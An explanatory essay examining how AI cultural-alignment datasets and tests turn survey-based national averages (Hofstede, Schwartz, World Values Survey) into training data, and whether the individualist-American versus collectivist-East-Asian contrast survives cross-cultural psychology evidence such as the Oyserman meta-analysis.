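# Do the cultural value contrasts assumed in AI alignment data hold up against cross-cultural psychology?

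## What do "cultural values" mean in alignment data and in psychology?

AI alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people want them to. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this involves collecting human judgments of answers and training the model on them. People in different countries judge differently, so developers and researchers also collect data meant to reflect the values of particular countries. Their ideas about those values come largely from cross-cultural psychology, which compares how people in different societies think and what they care about. The best-known contrast they draw on is between individualism, which puts personal independence first, and collectivism, which puts duties to one's group first. Americans usually serve as the example of individualism and East Asians as the example of collectivism.

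Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is from Japan and asks whether to put her career before her parents' wishes. The chatbot may well start with family duty if its developers built the usual cultural contrast into the training data, or it may tell her to follow her own path if they trained it mostly on American judgments. Both answers rest on a guess about her values, because the only fact the system has about her is that she is from Japan.

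Even the guess about Japan is uncertain, because obedience is a poor starting assumption about Japanese values. In the World Values Survey, a long-running poll of adults around the world, respondents choose from a list up to five qualities that children should learn at home. In the results that King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compiled for 24 countries, 3% of Japanese respondents chose obedience, the lowest share in any country, compared with 21% of Americans. Independence was chosen by 60% in Japan and 56% in the United States. Good manners did fit the stereotype, with 84% choosing them in Japan and 52% in the United States. The question is also about children, and obedience in a child is different from a grown daughter weighing her parents' wishes.

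### How a preference becomes part of a model

Much alignment data consists of preference pairs, in which an annotator sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. For the Japanese user, answer A might advise her to talk the plan through with her parents and give their wishes great weight, and answer B might advise her to decide first and tell them afterwards. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers gather many thousands of such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a number r, so that the numbers predict the choices. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal numbers mean an even split, and if A's number is higher by 1, people prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high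 numbers. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly.

The pair doesn't record why the annotator chose A. She may consult her own parents, or she may not but believe that Japanese people consult theirs. The data would be the same in either case, though the first choice expresses a value and the second a belief about other people's values.

Developers have a good reason to want culture-specific pairs all the same. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put value and opinion questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and compared the answers with those of some 50,000 respondents in Europe and Israel. For each person and question they took the distance between the person's answer and the model's, divided it by the number of answer options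 and subtracted the result from 1; the average over all questions is that person's alignment score. Richer and better-educated respondents, and those from the more Western countries, came out closer to the models. Country alone explained about as much of the variation in these scores as fifteen social and demographic variables together, and the combination explained clearly more than either. A developer who ignores country therefore throws away real information, and so does one who looks at nothing else. (The researchers prompted the models only in English, which may have pulled some answers westward.)

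### Four sources of scores

Psychologists use "value" to mean a general goal or standard that a person holds to be important. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, adds that values apply across situations and that people rank them. Obedience, for example, can matter at work, at school and at home, whereas an attitude concerns a particular thing. Because people rank their values, how they act depends on which values they will give up for others. The Japanese user's question involves this kind of trade-off.

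A country score is a number computed from the average survey answers of a country's respondents. Wightman and colleagues point out that most studies comparing language models with human values draw on a small set of surveys and on three frameworks, those of Geert Hofstede, Shalom Schwartz, and Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. A fourth source, the GLOBE project, comes from research on leadership. The four differ a good deal in their respondents and questions.

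Hofstede, a Dutch researcher, started from more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM employees had filled in around 1970. He recalls in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* that he first struggled to analyze the answers person by person, and that they made much more sense when he compared the mean answers of 40 countries. This changed the level of analysis (whether a claim is about persons or groups) from persons to countries. He derived his "dimensions", scales on which each country gets a position, from the country means. There are now six, including individualism–collectivism. In 2013, Hofstede defended the use of employees from one company as essential, because a valid comparison needs respondents who are alike in everything measurable except nationality.

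The current instrument is Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), or VSM 2013, with four questions for each dimension. For individualism, respondents imagine an ideal job and rate four things from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance): time for personal or home life, interesting work, job security, and a job that family and friends respect. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, set out the arithmetic, which comes down to this, apart from a constant:

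individualism = 35 × (security − personal time) + 35 × (respected job − interesting work)

Each term is a country's mean answer. Since low numbers mean high importance, the score rises where people care more about free time and interesting work than about security and a respected job. The weight of 35 also magnifies small differences, so two countries can score 40 points apart when their mean answers differ by less than 0.3 of a point on each of the four questions. None of the questions is about parents, except insofar as "family and friends" includes them.

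A worse problem is that the questionnaire's individualism scale has almost no internal consistency. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of the questionnaire's six scales to 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. If a scale's four questions measure one thing, countries that score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha measures this consistency, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. The alpha for individualism was 0.04. The new country scores correlated at only 0.23 with the published ones. Mismatched samples, which Hofstede complained about, don't explain the result, because alpha rose only to 0.13 when Gerlach and Eriksson kept only female students between 18 and 28. Hofstede's original six-question scale had an alpha of 0.77, so the result counts against the revised questionnaire more than against the idea of the dimension.

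*How Culturally Aligned are Large Language Models?* (Masoud, 2024) describes an early test that used VSM 2013 to compare GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, all since superseded, with the scores of the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Slovakia. The models misranked the fewest dimensions for the United States and the most for Saudi Arabia. That may well reflect a Western tilt in the models, but with scales this loose, some of the mismatch could come from the questionnaire.

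There is also more than one set of "Hofstede scores". The Culture Factor, the company that publishes the current figures, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that in 2023 it replaced the individualism scores with ones based on surveys from 2015 and 2016, and that the American score fell sharply. One reason it gives is that the IBM sample in the United States was mostly white. Scores run from 0 to 100, but a country's score has meaning only in comparison with another's. Hofstede himself takes the scores less literally than many people who use them. His *Dimension data matrix*, on his website, says that "dimensions do not exist" and advises treating the scores cautiously.

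Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, started with individuals instead. His theory names ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle in which neighboring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. "Choosing own goals" belongs to self-direction and "honoring parents and elders" to conformity, so the theory treats the Japanese user's dilemma as a conflict between these two values. By the time of the Schwartz proposal, the data covered 64,271 people in 67 countries, mostly schoolteachers and students, who rated several dozen values as guiding principles in their lives. The European Social Survey, which samples the general population, uses a simpler format with 21 short portraits. One describes a person who thinks it is important to come up with new ideas and be creative. Respondents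 mark how much the person is like them on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

Some people rate every value as important, so researchers correct each person's answers for that person's average rating. The corrected answers show which values the person ranks above others. Averaging these profiles gives a country's mean priorities, and a separate scheme of seven orientations is used to compare whole societies. Schwartz objects that Hofstede's dimensions distinguish national cultures but not individuals, and that most of the questions behind them are about work.

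The World Values Survey has the broadest reach, with samples of the general adult population in more than 100 societies and questions on religion, politics, family and much else. Inglehart and Welzel combined a handful of the answers into two scores for each country and plotted them as a map. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and includes the answers about obedient and independent children. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), traditional societies stress religion, parent–child ties and deference to authority. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values and indicates, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives. Both axes are therefore relevant to the Japanese user's question, but each also covers other matters. The second is partly based on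 an older set of questions about what goals one's country should pursue, which Schwartz criticizes as an indirect guide to personal values. In one study he cites, the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially when researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" among the options.

GLOBE surveyed middle managers in food processing, finance and telecommunications in 62 societies. They rated both how their society is and how it should be on seven-point scales. A country's score on each of nine dimensions is the average rating, calculated separately for "practices" (how society is) and "values" (how it should be). Taras and Steel (2009), in *Beyond Hofstede*, doubt that the practice questions measure practices. In a typical one, managers rate whether being accepted by the other members of a group is very important in their society. A manager who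 agrees is reporting a perceived norm, meaning what she believes her community values, which she may not value herself.

### How large is a difference, and what follows from it?

Scores on such different scales are usually compared using the standardized difference, or Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people within the groups vary. If country A averages 4.4 on a six-point question and country B averages 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, then d = (4.4 − 4.0) / 1 = 0.4. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 34% of the people in B score above the average person in A. If people within each country agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gap would give d = 0.8 and the share would drop to 21%. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rough labels, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.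 A table of country scores from 0 to 100 leaves out the standard deviation, so nobody can calculate d from it.

The claim "Japan is more collectivist than the United States" can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support the others.

The mildest claim is that countries differ on average. Few researchers dispute this in general, though an average difference need not be cultural. Taras and Steel list other causes, such as people understanding a question differently or habitually choosing extreme answers. They also asked 36 leading scholars how far culture determines each of 27 supposedly cultural dimensions. Close to 80% replied. In their opinion, culture has little or no effect on most of the dimensions, including most facets of individualism–collectivism.

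A stronger claim, that the differences are large, requires d or the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variance in a measure that lies between countries. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) found that in 83% of its samples, the average ranking of the ten values correlated at 0.80 or more with one ranking common to all. By contrast, *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities. Countries with similar rankings can still differ on a single value. For example, two countries can both rank benevolence near the top but disagree about how much conformity matters.

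A chatbot that answers the woman from Japan as "a Japanese person" assumes the strongest claim, that her country's average describes her. Hofstede himself, in his BBVA OpenMind essay, calls applying national dimensions to individuals a common error, the ecological fallacy. The Culture Factor also concedes that not everyone reflects the national culture, but maintains that a country's score is still meaningful because everyone in the country grew up in that culture. How much a country's score reveals about one person depends on d. If d is 0.4 and one person is picked at random from each of two countries, guessing that the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher score will be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess.

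## How do cultural contrasts get into training data and tests?

Cultural contrasts usually get into training data indirectly, when researchers turn tables of survey results into text that a model can learn from. They add an assumption at nearly every step. Few training examples state outright that, for instance, Japanese people defer to their parents. Other projects, such as Community Alignment, collect new judgments from people in several countries, but that costs far more than downloading a table.

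### From a country's average to a model's opinion

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that is, trained the finished model a little further on new examples. They started from 50 World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, migration and security, and made separate models for nine cultures at a cost of $6 per model. One question asks whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life, which is close to the Japanese user's dilemma.

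The researchers first used averages to reduce each culture's respondents to one correct answer per question, which assumes that an average can represent everyone. If half the people in a country strongly agree with a statement (coded 1) and half strongly disagree (coded 4), the average is 2.5, halfway between "agree" and "disagree", even though nobody gave that answer.

Li and colleagues defined cultures by language. Answers from Jordan and Iraq represent Arabic culture, and answers from Mexico and Argentina represent Spanish culture. A Moroccan user therefore gets the values of two countries that may have little in common with hers except language. They acknowledge that the boundaries of cultures are unclear.

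Fifty examples are too few for training, so GPT-4 helped rephrase each question into about ten variants, and every variant kept the original answer. This assumes people would answer the reworded questions the same way. A check with 50 people supported the method in general, but in one published variant, the survey's question about making one's parents proud became a question about bringing "vanity to my parents."

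Finally, the model learns to give the answer as its own opinion. The training answer on whether men make better political leaders than women is "strongly agree" for Arabic and "disagree" for English. A Jordanian woman who disagrees affects the data only by shifting the average slightly.

Li and colleagues measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of offensive posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The nine models' F1 scores were on average 8.1% better than GPT-3.5's and 9.5% better than those of Google's Gemini Pro. But nearly all of the 59 public test sets concern hate speech, spam and similar material, so the result suggests that the training helps with content moderation. It gives little evidence of whether the Arabic model describes what Arabic speakers value. Li and colleagues present the work as mainly about understanding values, with value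 alignment as a possible extension.

*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that relying on the survey alone can make models' pictures of different cultures too alike and interfere with their factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia text and short stories about social norms made the adapted models more distinct from one another. But distinctness is a risky goal, because real populations overlap a great deal and a model can become more distinct by exaggerating real differences.

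### Models that play members of a culture

A survey answer such as "strongly agree" gives no reasons. *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) used conversations between language models to supply them. One copy of GPT-3.5 played Lily, representing English-speaking culture, and another played a "delegate" such as Abdul, for Arabic culture, or Javier, for Spanish culture. The project turned about 4,100 questions and answers from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys into 41,000 training samples for eight cultures.

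For example, on the question about proud parents, the researchers gave Abdul his culture's survey answer and told him to keep to it. Without that instruction, they report, his opinions contradicted those of Arabic people. GPT-4 then extracted opinions from the dialogue and compared them with the survey answer. If an opinion contradicted it, the procedure rewrote the opinion and kept the new version only if it matched the survey answer. One extracted opinion is that "the Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success".

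The survey respondents said that they wanted to make their parents proud, but they didn't say why, so the reason comes from the model. The rewriting step also turns a share of the people in certain countries into "the Arabian" and removes the disagreement that any real group of Arabic speakers would show. The step does have a sensible purpose, because without it GPT-3.5 might have given Abdul American opinions.

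CulturePark's models beat GPT-4 at content moderation in five of the eight cultures and came close in the other three. They also came closer than GPT-4 to the published Hofstede scores. In another experiment, 24 people learned about a culture by chatting with either one of these models or GPT-4, then tried to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as that culture would. Those who used CulturePark's models came closer to the country scores, with an average distance of 176 against 216, and were more satisfied. Many participants complained that GPT-4 was vague. Some of that vagueness may have been accurate, since "it depends on the person" is a fair answer to many questions about Koreans or Germans, but a test that measures distance from country scores gives no credit for it. Li, Teney and colleagues acknowledge other limits, mainly that they relied on GPT-3.5 and covered few cultures for which data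 are scarce. In an appendix, they accept that cultures are fluid and not homogeneous, and defend dividing them by language because most test sets do so.

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, have the more modest aim of making a model's answers match the spread of answers in a country. They also check simulated individuals, since a model could get the totals right while assigning opinions to the wrong people. Their method, CLCA, begins with everyday scenes that GPT-4 adapts to a culture. Anthony might become Kenji, and a London bar might become a teahouse in Suzhou. Two copies of a large Llama model then act out the scene, with context from Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map in their instructions. The contrast enters the data through these instructions, which describe what each culture is supposed to be like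 before the dialogue begins.

After GPT-4 filters the conversations for quality, a model writes down the intention behind each turn. In one example, a speaker wants to show interest in Wang Lei's project while staying humble and respectful, "as is expected in Chinese culture" toward someone older or of higher status. This describes a perceived norm, which a Chinese speaker might follow at work without thinking that deference matters much in life. However, the smaller models trained on these conversations are then asked about social values.

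Liu and colleagues tested seven models on 44 World Values Survey questions for Britain, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan, with 1,000 simulated respondents per country. They measured the mismatch between the models' answers and the real ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The mismatch shrank for six of the seven models, but often only slightly. It fell most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.60 to 0.51, and rose a little for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's mismatch fell by 0.18 for Germany, its largest improvement, compared with 0.05 for China and 0.07 for Japan. Teaching the model East Asian norms therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The researchers call their results early evidence and note that GPT-4's verdicts are only a proxy for the quality of the conversations.

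*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CultureSPA, a method that needs no outside description of a culture. A model answers generated questions on cultural topics twice, once with no culture specified and once as a member of a given culture. The researchers then fine-tune the model on cases where its answer changes. They report better alignment with several cultures and no loss of general ability. But the contrasts come from the model's existing picture of each country, and selecting changed answers favors points on which the model portrays countries as different over those on which it portrays them as similar.

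### Political claims and forced choices

Other researchers label texts by the values they supposedly express. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues did this with political debates in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026). They collected 1,534 opening claims from Kialo, a debating website, and kept 281 that had at least three votes and seemed relevant to one of Hofstede's six dimensions.

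Four language models, two American and two Chinese, each voted on what was relevant, once in English and once in Chinese, and four of the eight votes were enough. The same models then scored what agreement with a claim would reveal, from −2 to +2, with 0 not allowed. For example, "Organ donation should be mandatory" got −2 on individualism, so agreeing with it counts as strongly collectivist. Disagreement always gets the opposite score, so a person who rejects mandatory donation because the family should decide would count as a strong individualist.

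Four people checked a sample of 56 claims. They accepted about 95% of the relevance labels, but their individualism scores differed by an average of 1.2 points, a large gap for this scale. The median of their scores differed from the models' median by only 0.52. Negru and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the annotators' different backgrounds, which they list as American, EU and Eastern European. The list includes no Chinese background, although the dataset is mainly meant to compare American and Chinese models.

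In Negru and colleagues' main result, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 together differed from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. However, this comparison included only the claims on which the two groups of models had answered differently. That filter makes the gap look larger, though it doesn't determine which group comes out as more individualist. Over all 116 claims about individualism, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.15 in English, and DeepSeek and Qwen each averaged 0.13 in Chinese. Only Llama stood out, at 0.35. The researchers note that they tested just two models per country and that no Chinese speaker checked the machine translations. They also acknowledge that DeepSeek fits the Chinese scores poorly on several dimensions, and suggest that the two Chinese models may reflect different but equally valid sides of Chinese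 culture.

For *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write dilemmas and selected 600 of them, whereas claims on Kialo come from arguments that people really had. The dilemmas cover ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and are set in families, workplaces or legal settings. Each offers two options at opposite ends of one of the map's axes. For example, the question about the importance of God can become a dilemma in which the model must support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones.

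The researchers read the probabilities that the model gives to A and B instead of having it write an answer, because models often politely refuse to answer value questions. They calculate the share that goes to the secular or self-expressive option and average it over many dilemmas. This gives the model a position on the map that they can compare with a country's.

The dilemmas don't mention any country, so the contrast between countries comes from the personas. For each question, the researchers took a country's mean, found the nearest answer option and put its wording into a description of one person, such as Aarav from India or Minh from Vietnam. This rounding gives the persona a definite opinion even when the country is divided, and mistakes are easy to miss. For example, Soren from Denmark is "not very happy" and Mateo from Mexico is "not at all happy", although people in both countries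 report high happiness in surveys. The scale was probably reversed during the conversion.

Dang and colleagues checked whether the dilemmas measure what the survey measures, using 65 Vietnamese respondents. Direct survey answers were significantly related to choices in the matching dilemmas for six of the ten questions. The correlations were fairly strong for God (0.65) and respect for authority (0.58), but negative for trust. The happiness question failed the check because the survey asks how happy people are, whereas the dilemmas ask them to choose between happiness and duty.

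In the main experiment, Dang and colleagues tried to move three small models toward the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam by adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activity. Combined with the detailed personas, this brought the models significantly closer to the country's position in 22 of 24 cases. But pushing a model along one axis also shifted it along the other. When the researchers used the pattern alone, this side effect was 72% to 81% as large as the intended shift. A developer who tries to make a model less religious could therefore also change how much it favors self-expression. The researchers warn that country averages are coarse targets that can hide subcultures and individuals, and that a choice between two options cannot capture how people behave in context.

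### Country scores as the answer key

Contrasts can also enter through tests, and developers who train a model to do well on a test will teach it whatever assumptions are built into the answer key. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to act like a person from the United States, China or an Arab country, and asked them each of Hofstede's 24 questions five times. They calculated scores for Hofstede's six dimensions and compared how the three regions ranked with the published rankings. The published ranking for individualism puts the United States first, the Arab countries second and China third.

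Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other. GPT-4 averaged 0.11 over the six dimensions, GPT-3.5 −0.39 and Llama 2 −0.73. These averages are unreliable because three regions make only three pairs, and a random order would match the published one perfectly one time in six. When Masoud and colleagues changed only the settings that control randomness, GPT-3.5's average varied between −0.39 and 0.39. GPT-4 misplaced the United States on every dimension, although the models had done best on the United States in Masoud's four-country test.

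A ranking also ignores the size of a difference. Applying Hofstede's formula to GPT-4's published mean answers makes the American persona 119 points more individualist than the Chinese one, a gap larger than the whole scale from 0 to 100. Masoud and colleagues chose Hofstede's framework for its wide coverage, though they list the usual objections to it and worry that the choice of countries influences the result. The practice continues in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), which treats 20 sets of answers from one model as a "population" and measures its distance from the American and Chinese scores.

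In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) used requests for advice instead of questionnaires, which is closer to what chatbots do. They wrote 50 requests for each of five Hofstede dimensions, partly with GPT-3.5's help, and gave them to five models. They either told the model to answer as if it were "proudly and thoroughly" from one of 36 countries or gave it the request in that country's language. In one request, the user can help protect relatives who have weak immune systems by taking a medicine that makes the user very ill. Taking it counts as the collectivist choice and refusing it as the individualist one.

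Kharchenko and colleagues acknowledge that Hofstede's research was largely about work, yet their answer key uses his country scores to predict what people would do for a sick family. Plenty of people in individualist countries would take the medicine. The test also expects the share of individualist advice to rise with a country's score, so a country's average determines what advice an individual user should hear.

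With the country personas, the correlation between a country's individualism score and the share of individualist answers ranged from 0.18 for Llama 3 to 0.46 for GPT-4o and Command R+. The researchers conclude that models can distinguish opposing values but don't consistently follow them when giving advice. But the correlations would look the same if the models answered as people in those countries would and the scores were poor predictors of how people respond to such dilemmas.

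Whether a model is judged to stereotype Japan can depend on which country scores the test uses. Kharchenko and colleagues used newer scores, which put Japan at 62 on individualism and the United States at 60. Command R+ gave individualist advice 72% of the time as an American but only 20% of the time as a Japanese person. The researchers count this as stereotyping and suspect that English-language texts are the cause. Under the older scores, which put the United States far above Japan, the same answers would have counted as cultural understanding in a similar test.

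Kharchenko and colleagues concede that giving each country a number can stereotype its people and hide those who differ. They add that they aren't experts on Hofstede's theory, and that the prompts may reflect the perspective of the student who wrote them, a second-generation immigrant at an American university. Still, they recommend that models use verified Hofstede scores when making cultural assumptions, and that users be told when this happens so they can ignore the advice.

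### Which assumptions each dataset makes

In the table, direction means which country stands at which end of a contrast, and size means how far apart the countries are. The third column shows whether a dataset treats a country's average as a description of a person, and the last shows whether it carries a value over from one kind of situation to another. Direction is the easiest to defend because most of these projects take it from surveys. Projects that aim only to match a country's answers have the least need to assume that the average describes a person, but that assumption becomes unavoidable once a model advises a particular user.

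| Dataset or test | Direction | Size | Country average describes a person | Same value across situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM | From survey answers | Exaggerated: one answer per culture | Yes | Yes: from survey opinions to content moderation |
| CulturePark | From survey answers | Exaggerated: contradicting opinions rewritten | Yes: "the Arabian" | Yes: from survey opinions to content moderation |
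| CLCA | From Hofstede and the Inglehart–Welzel map | Checked against the spread of real answers | Partly: in the role-play, not in the stated aim | Yes: from role-play to survey answers |
| CultureSPA | From the model's own beliefs | Probably exaggerated: favors answers that change | Yes: one model answer per culture | Little: mostly survey-style questions |
| Debate statements, Negru and colleagues | Country scores only as a comparison | Exaggerated in the headline comparison | No: describes models | Yes: from political opinions to general values |
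| Dilemmas, Dang and colleagues | From survey averages, in the personas | Fixed by each country's position on the map | Yes, in the personas | Yes, with a check in one country |
| Hofstede test, Masoud and colleagues | From country scores | None: compares ranks only | Yes: one persona per region | No: uses the original questionnaire |
| Advice test, Kharchenko and colleagues | From country scores | Loose: answers should rise with the score | Yes: sets the advice for a user | Yes: from work to family, health and society |

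## Are Americans individualists and East Asians collectivists?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether Americans are more individualist than East Asians. When people describe themselves, Chinese respondents usually differ from Americans in the expected direction, but Japanese and Korean respondents often don't.

### What 83 studies found

Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002), in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, tested the belief that European Americans are more individualist and less collectivist than everyone else. As far as they knew, nobody had tested it systematically before. They searched English-language research from 1980 to 1999 and pooled 83 studies. Fifty compared Americans or Canadians with people in other countries, and 35 compared European Americans with other Americans (two did both).

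Participants mostly rated how much they agreed with statements about themselves, for example that they like their privacy (individualism) or would help a relative in financial difficulty (collectivism). The researchers counted 27 distinct questionnaires. Most of the individualism scales covered personal independence and most of the collectivism scales covered duty to one's group, but beyond that they had less in common. More than 80% of the studies used undergraduates.

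For each comparison, Oyserman and colleagues calculated Cohen's d, corrected it for small samples, and then took a weighted average for each country. They analyzed individualism and collectivism separately because a person can value both independence and duty. They call a d below 0.4 small, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above that large, which differs slightly from Cohen's own labels.

In the table, a positive number means Americans scored higher, so the stereotype predicts positive numbers for individualism and negative ones for collectivism. The number of comparisons is in brackets. Numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 are not significantly different from zero, except for Japan's 0.06, which is only barely significant.

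| Americans compared with | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.25 (15) | 0.06 (17) |
| South Korea | 0.39 (5) | −0.06 (7) |
| Mainland China | 0.46 (4) | −0.66 (9) |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 (8) | −0.18 (12) |
| Taiwan | 0.77 (2) | −1.06 (3) |
| India | 0.29 (3) | −0.56 (3) |
| Indonesia | 0.08 (2) | −0.30 (2) |
| Germany | 0.01 (3) | 0.07 (2) |
| African Americans | −0.31 (19) | −0.04 (20) |
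| Asian Americans | 0.24 (28) | −0.39 (31) |
| Latino Americans | −0.01 (21) | −0.21 (23) |

Oyserman and colleagues found that Americans tended to be more individualist and less collectivist than others, but the differences were often small, and Americans were not less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. The difference in individualism between Americans and Japanese was d = 0.25, which means that a randomly chosen American will be more individualist than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 57% of the time. On collectivism the odds are practically even.

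The Chinese samples come closest to the stereotype. The paper's abstract reports large effects for them on both measures, but by the paper's own labels only Taiwan's effects are large on both, based on two comparisons for individualism and three for collectivism. Mainland China shows moderate effects on both, and Hong Kong's difference in collectivism is small.

Nigerians (−0.96) and Israelis (−1.00) differed from Americans on collectivism far more than most East Asian samples did, so East Asia isn't the clearest contrast with the United States. Within the United States, Latinos scored the same as European Americans on individualism, and African Americans scored higher. These results don't support a dataset that assigns independence to "Americans" when the label refers to white Americans.

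### How the choice of questions changes the answer

The results behind these averages differ widely between studies. For the 15 individualism comparisons with Japan, Q, a statistic that measures how much results vary, was 549. It would be around 14 if the comparisons had all measured the same difference and varied only by chance.

The results depend heavily on what the questionnaires cover. Americans were more individualist than Japanese people (0.49) in the 11 comparisons whose scales included being unique, but the Japanese were clearly more individualist (−0.66) in the four whose scales left it out. The difference rose to 0.82 when the scales included privacy, though both of those comparisons used the same scale, so something else about it may be responsible. When the scales included competition, the difference disappeared.

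The results for collectivism also depend on what the scales include. Japanese respondents scored slightly higher than Americans when the scales included a preference for working in groups, and lower when they didn't. Mainland Chinese respondents scored higher than Americans whatever the scales included, but the difference was much larger when the scales covered harmony within the group (−0.98) than when they didn't (−0.23).

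Some collectivism scales include questions about whether people consult others before they decide. Including these questions generally made Americans look more collectivist relative to others, and Oyserman and colleagues conclude that seeking advice is part of an American way of relating to people. An annotator who prefers the answer "talk it through with your parents" for the Japanese user may therefore be expressing something that many Americans value too. Giving way to the parents afterwards is closer to duty, which is the core of what most collectivism scales measure.

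More reliable scales strengthen the evidence that Americans are more individualist than the Japanese, but they don't support the stereotype that the Japanese are more collectivist. On the more reliable individualism scales, the American lead rose to 0.48, a moderate difference. The lead was also larger among adults who weren't students (0.44), but only two comparisons included them. On the more reliable collectivism scales, Americans scored slightly higher than the Japanese, by 0.12. Random error can obscure a difference but not reverse it, so Oyserman and colleagues suspect that the more and less reliable scales measure different things in Japan.

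Fiske (2002), in *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, drew a harsher conclusion from the same results. He argued that if small changes in scales or samples produce markedly different findings, the concepts themselves may not be valid. Oyserman and colleagues replied to Fiske and three other commentators, Bond, Kitayama and Miller, in *Cultural Psychology, A New Look* (2002). They agreed that the concern was warranted but said the two concepts still helped to organize research on culture and the mind. They proposed a broader model that also covered features of the society and the immediate situation, and how people interpret them.

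That is a reasonable defense of a research topic but a much weaker defense of a training label, because a developer who marks an answer as "collectivist" needs to know whether the word refers to duty, harmony, group work or asking for advice, and the Japanese results differ for each.

Hofstede's original individualism index was similarly vague. It rested mainly on six questions about work. According to Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, a country scored as more individualist if its IBM employees cared about personal time, freedom in how they did their jobs, and challenging work, and less individualist if they cared about training, good physical working conditions, and making full use of their skills. Heine and colleagues ask why wanting good ventilation should make anyone a collectivist. They suspect the index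 became popular because its ranking, with the United States at the top and Asian and Latin American countries near the bottom, matched what people already believed. On this account, much of the stereotype's authority comes from the name Hofstede gave his dimension.

They do accept that the rough order of countries has some support. For example, a country's score is related to whether its main language lets speakers drop pronouns such as "I". So the index may be useful for ranking countries even if its name is misleading.

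### Do people rate themselves against their compatriots?

Heine and colleagues nevertheless defend the stereotype about Japan. They think the questionnaires hide a real difference, because people judge themselves by comparison with those around them. A man of 5 feet 9 may call himself tall in a country where the average is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 may call himself short where the average is 6 feet. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect.

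When people rate themselves against their compatriots, a difference between countries can disappear. Suppose that people in country A follow their parents' wishes in 6 of 10 big decisions on average, and people in country B in 3 of 10. A questionnaire asks them to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they respect their parents' wishes. If they compare themselves only with their compatriots, a person at the local average chooses 4, and each decision above or below that average moves the rating by one point. A woman in A who gives way 5 times chooses 3. A woman in B who gives way 4 times chooses 5, so she appears more dutiful than the woman in A although she gives way less often. Both countries average 4 on the questionnaire, which hides the real difference of three decisions.

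People probably don't judge themselves by local standards alone. If they weigh the local average and a standard shared by both countries equally, the countries' ratings differ by 1.5 points, half the true gap. Cross-cultural surveys would then understate differences but still detect them.

By this arithmetic, the effect can shrink a gap between averages to zero but can't reverse it. It could therefore explain why Americans and Koreans look equally collectivist, but not, by itself, why the Japanese sometimes look less collectivist than Americans. That reversal would also require Japanese respondents to overestimate how dutiful their compatriots are, so that the typical person feels less dutiful than average. The stereotype of East Asians as collectivists could encourage that mistake.

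To support their explanation, Heine and colleagues first reviewed 76 comparisons of East Asians and North Americans on individualism and collectivism subscales. Only 42 went in the expected direction, about what chance would produce. They then asked 14 professors who specialized in Japan whether each of the 23 statements in a widely used scale fitted Japanese people or North Americans better. None of the professors were psychologists, and they had spent an average of nearly 24 years in Japan. For every statement, the majority gave the answer that the stereotype predicts.

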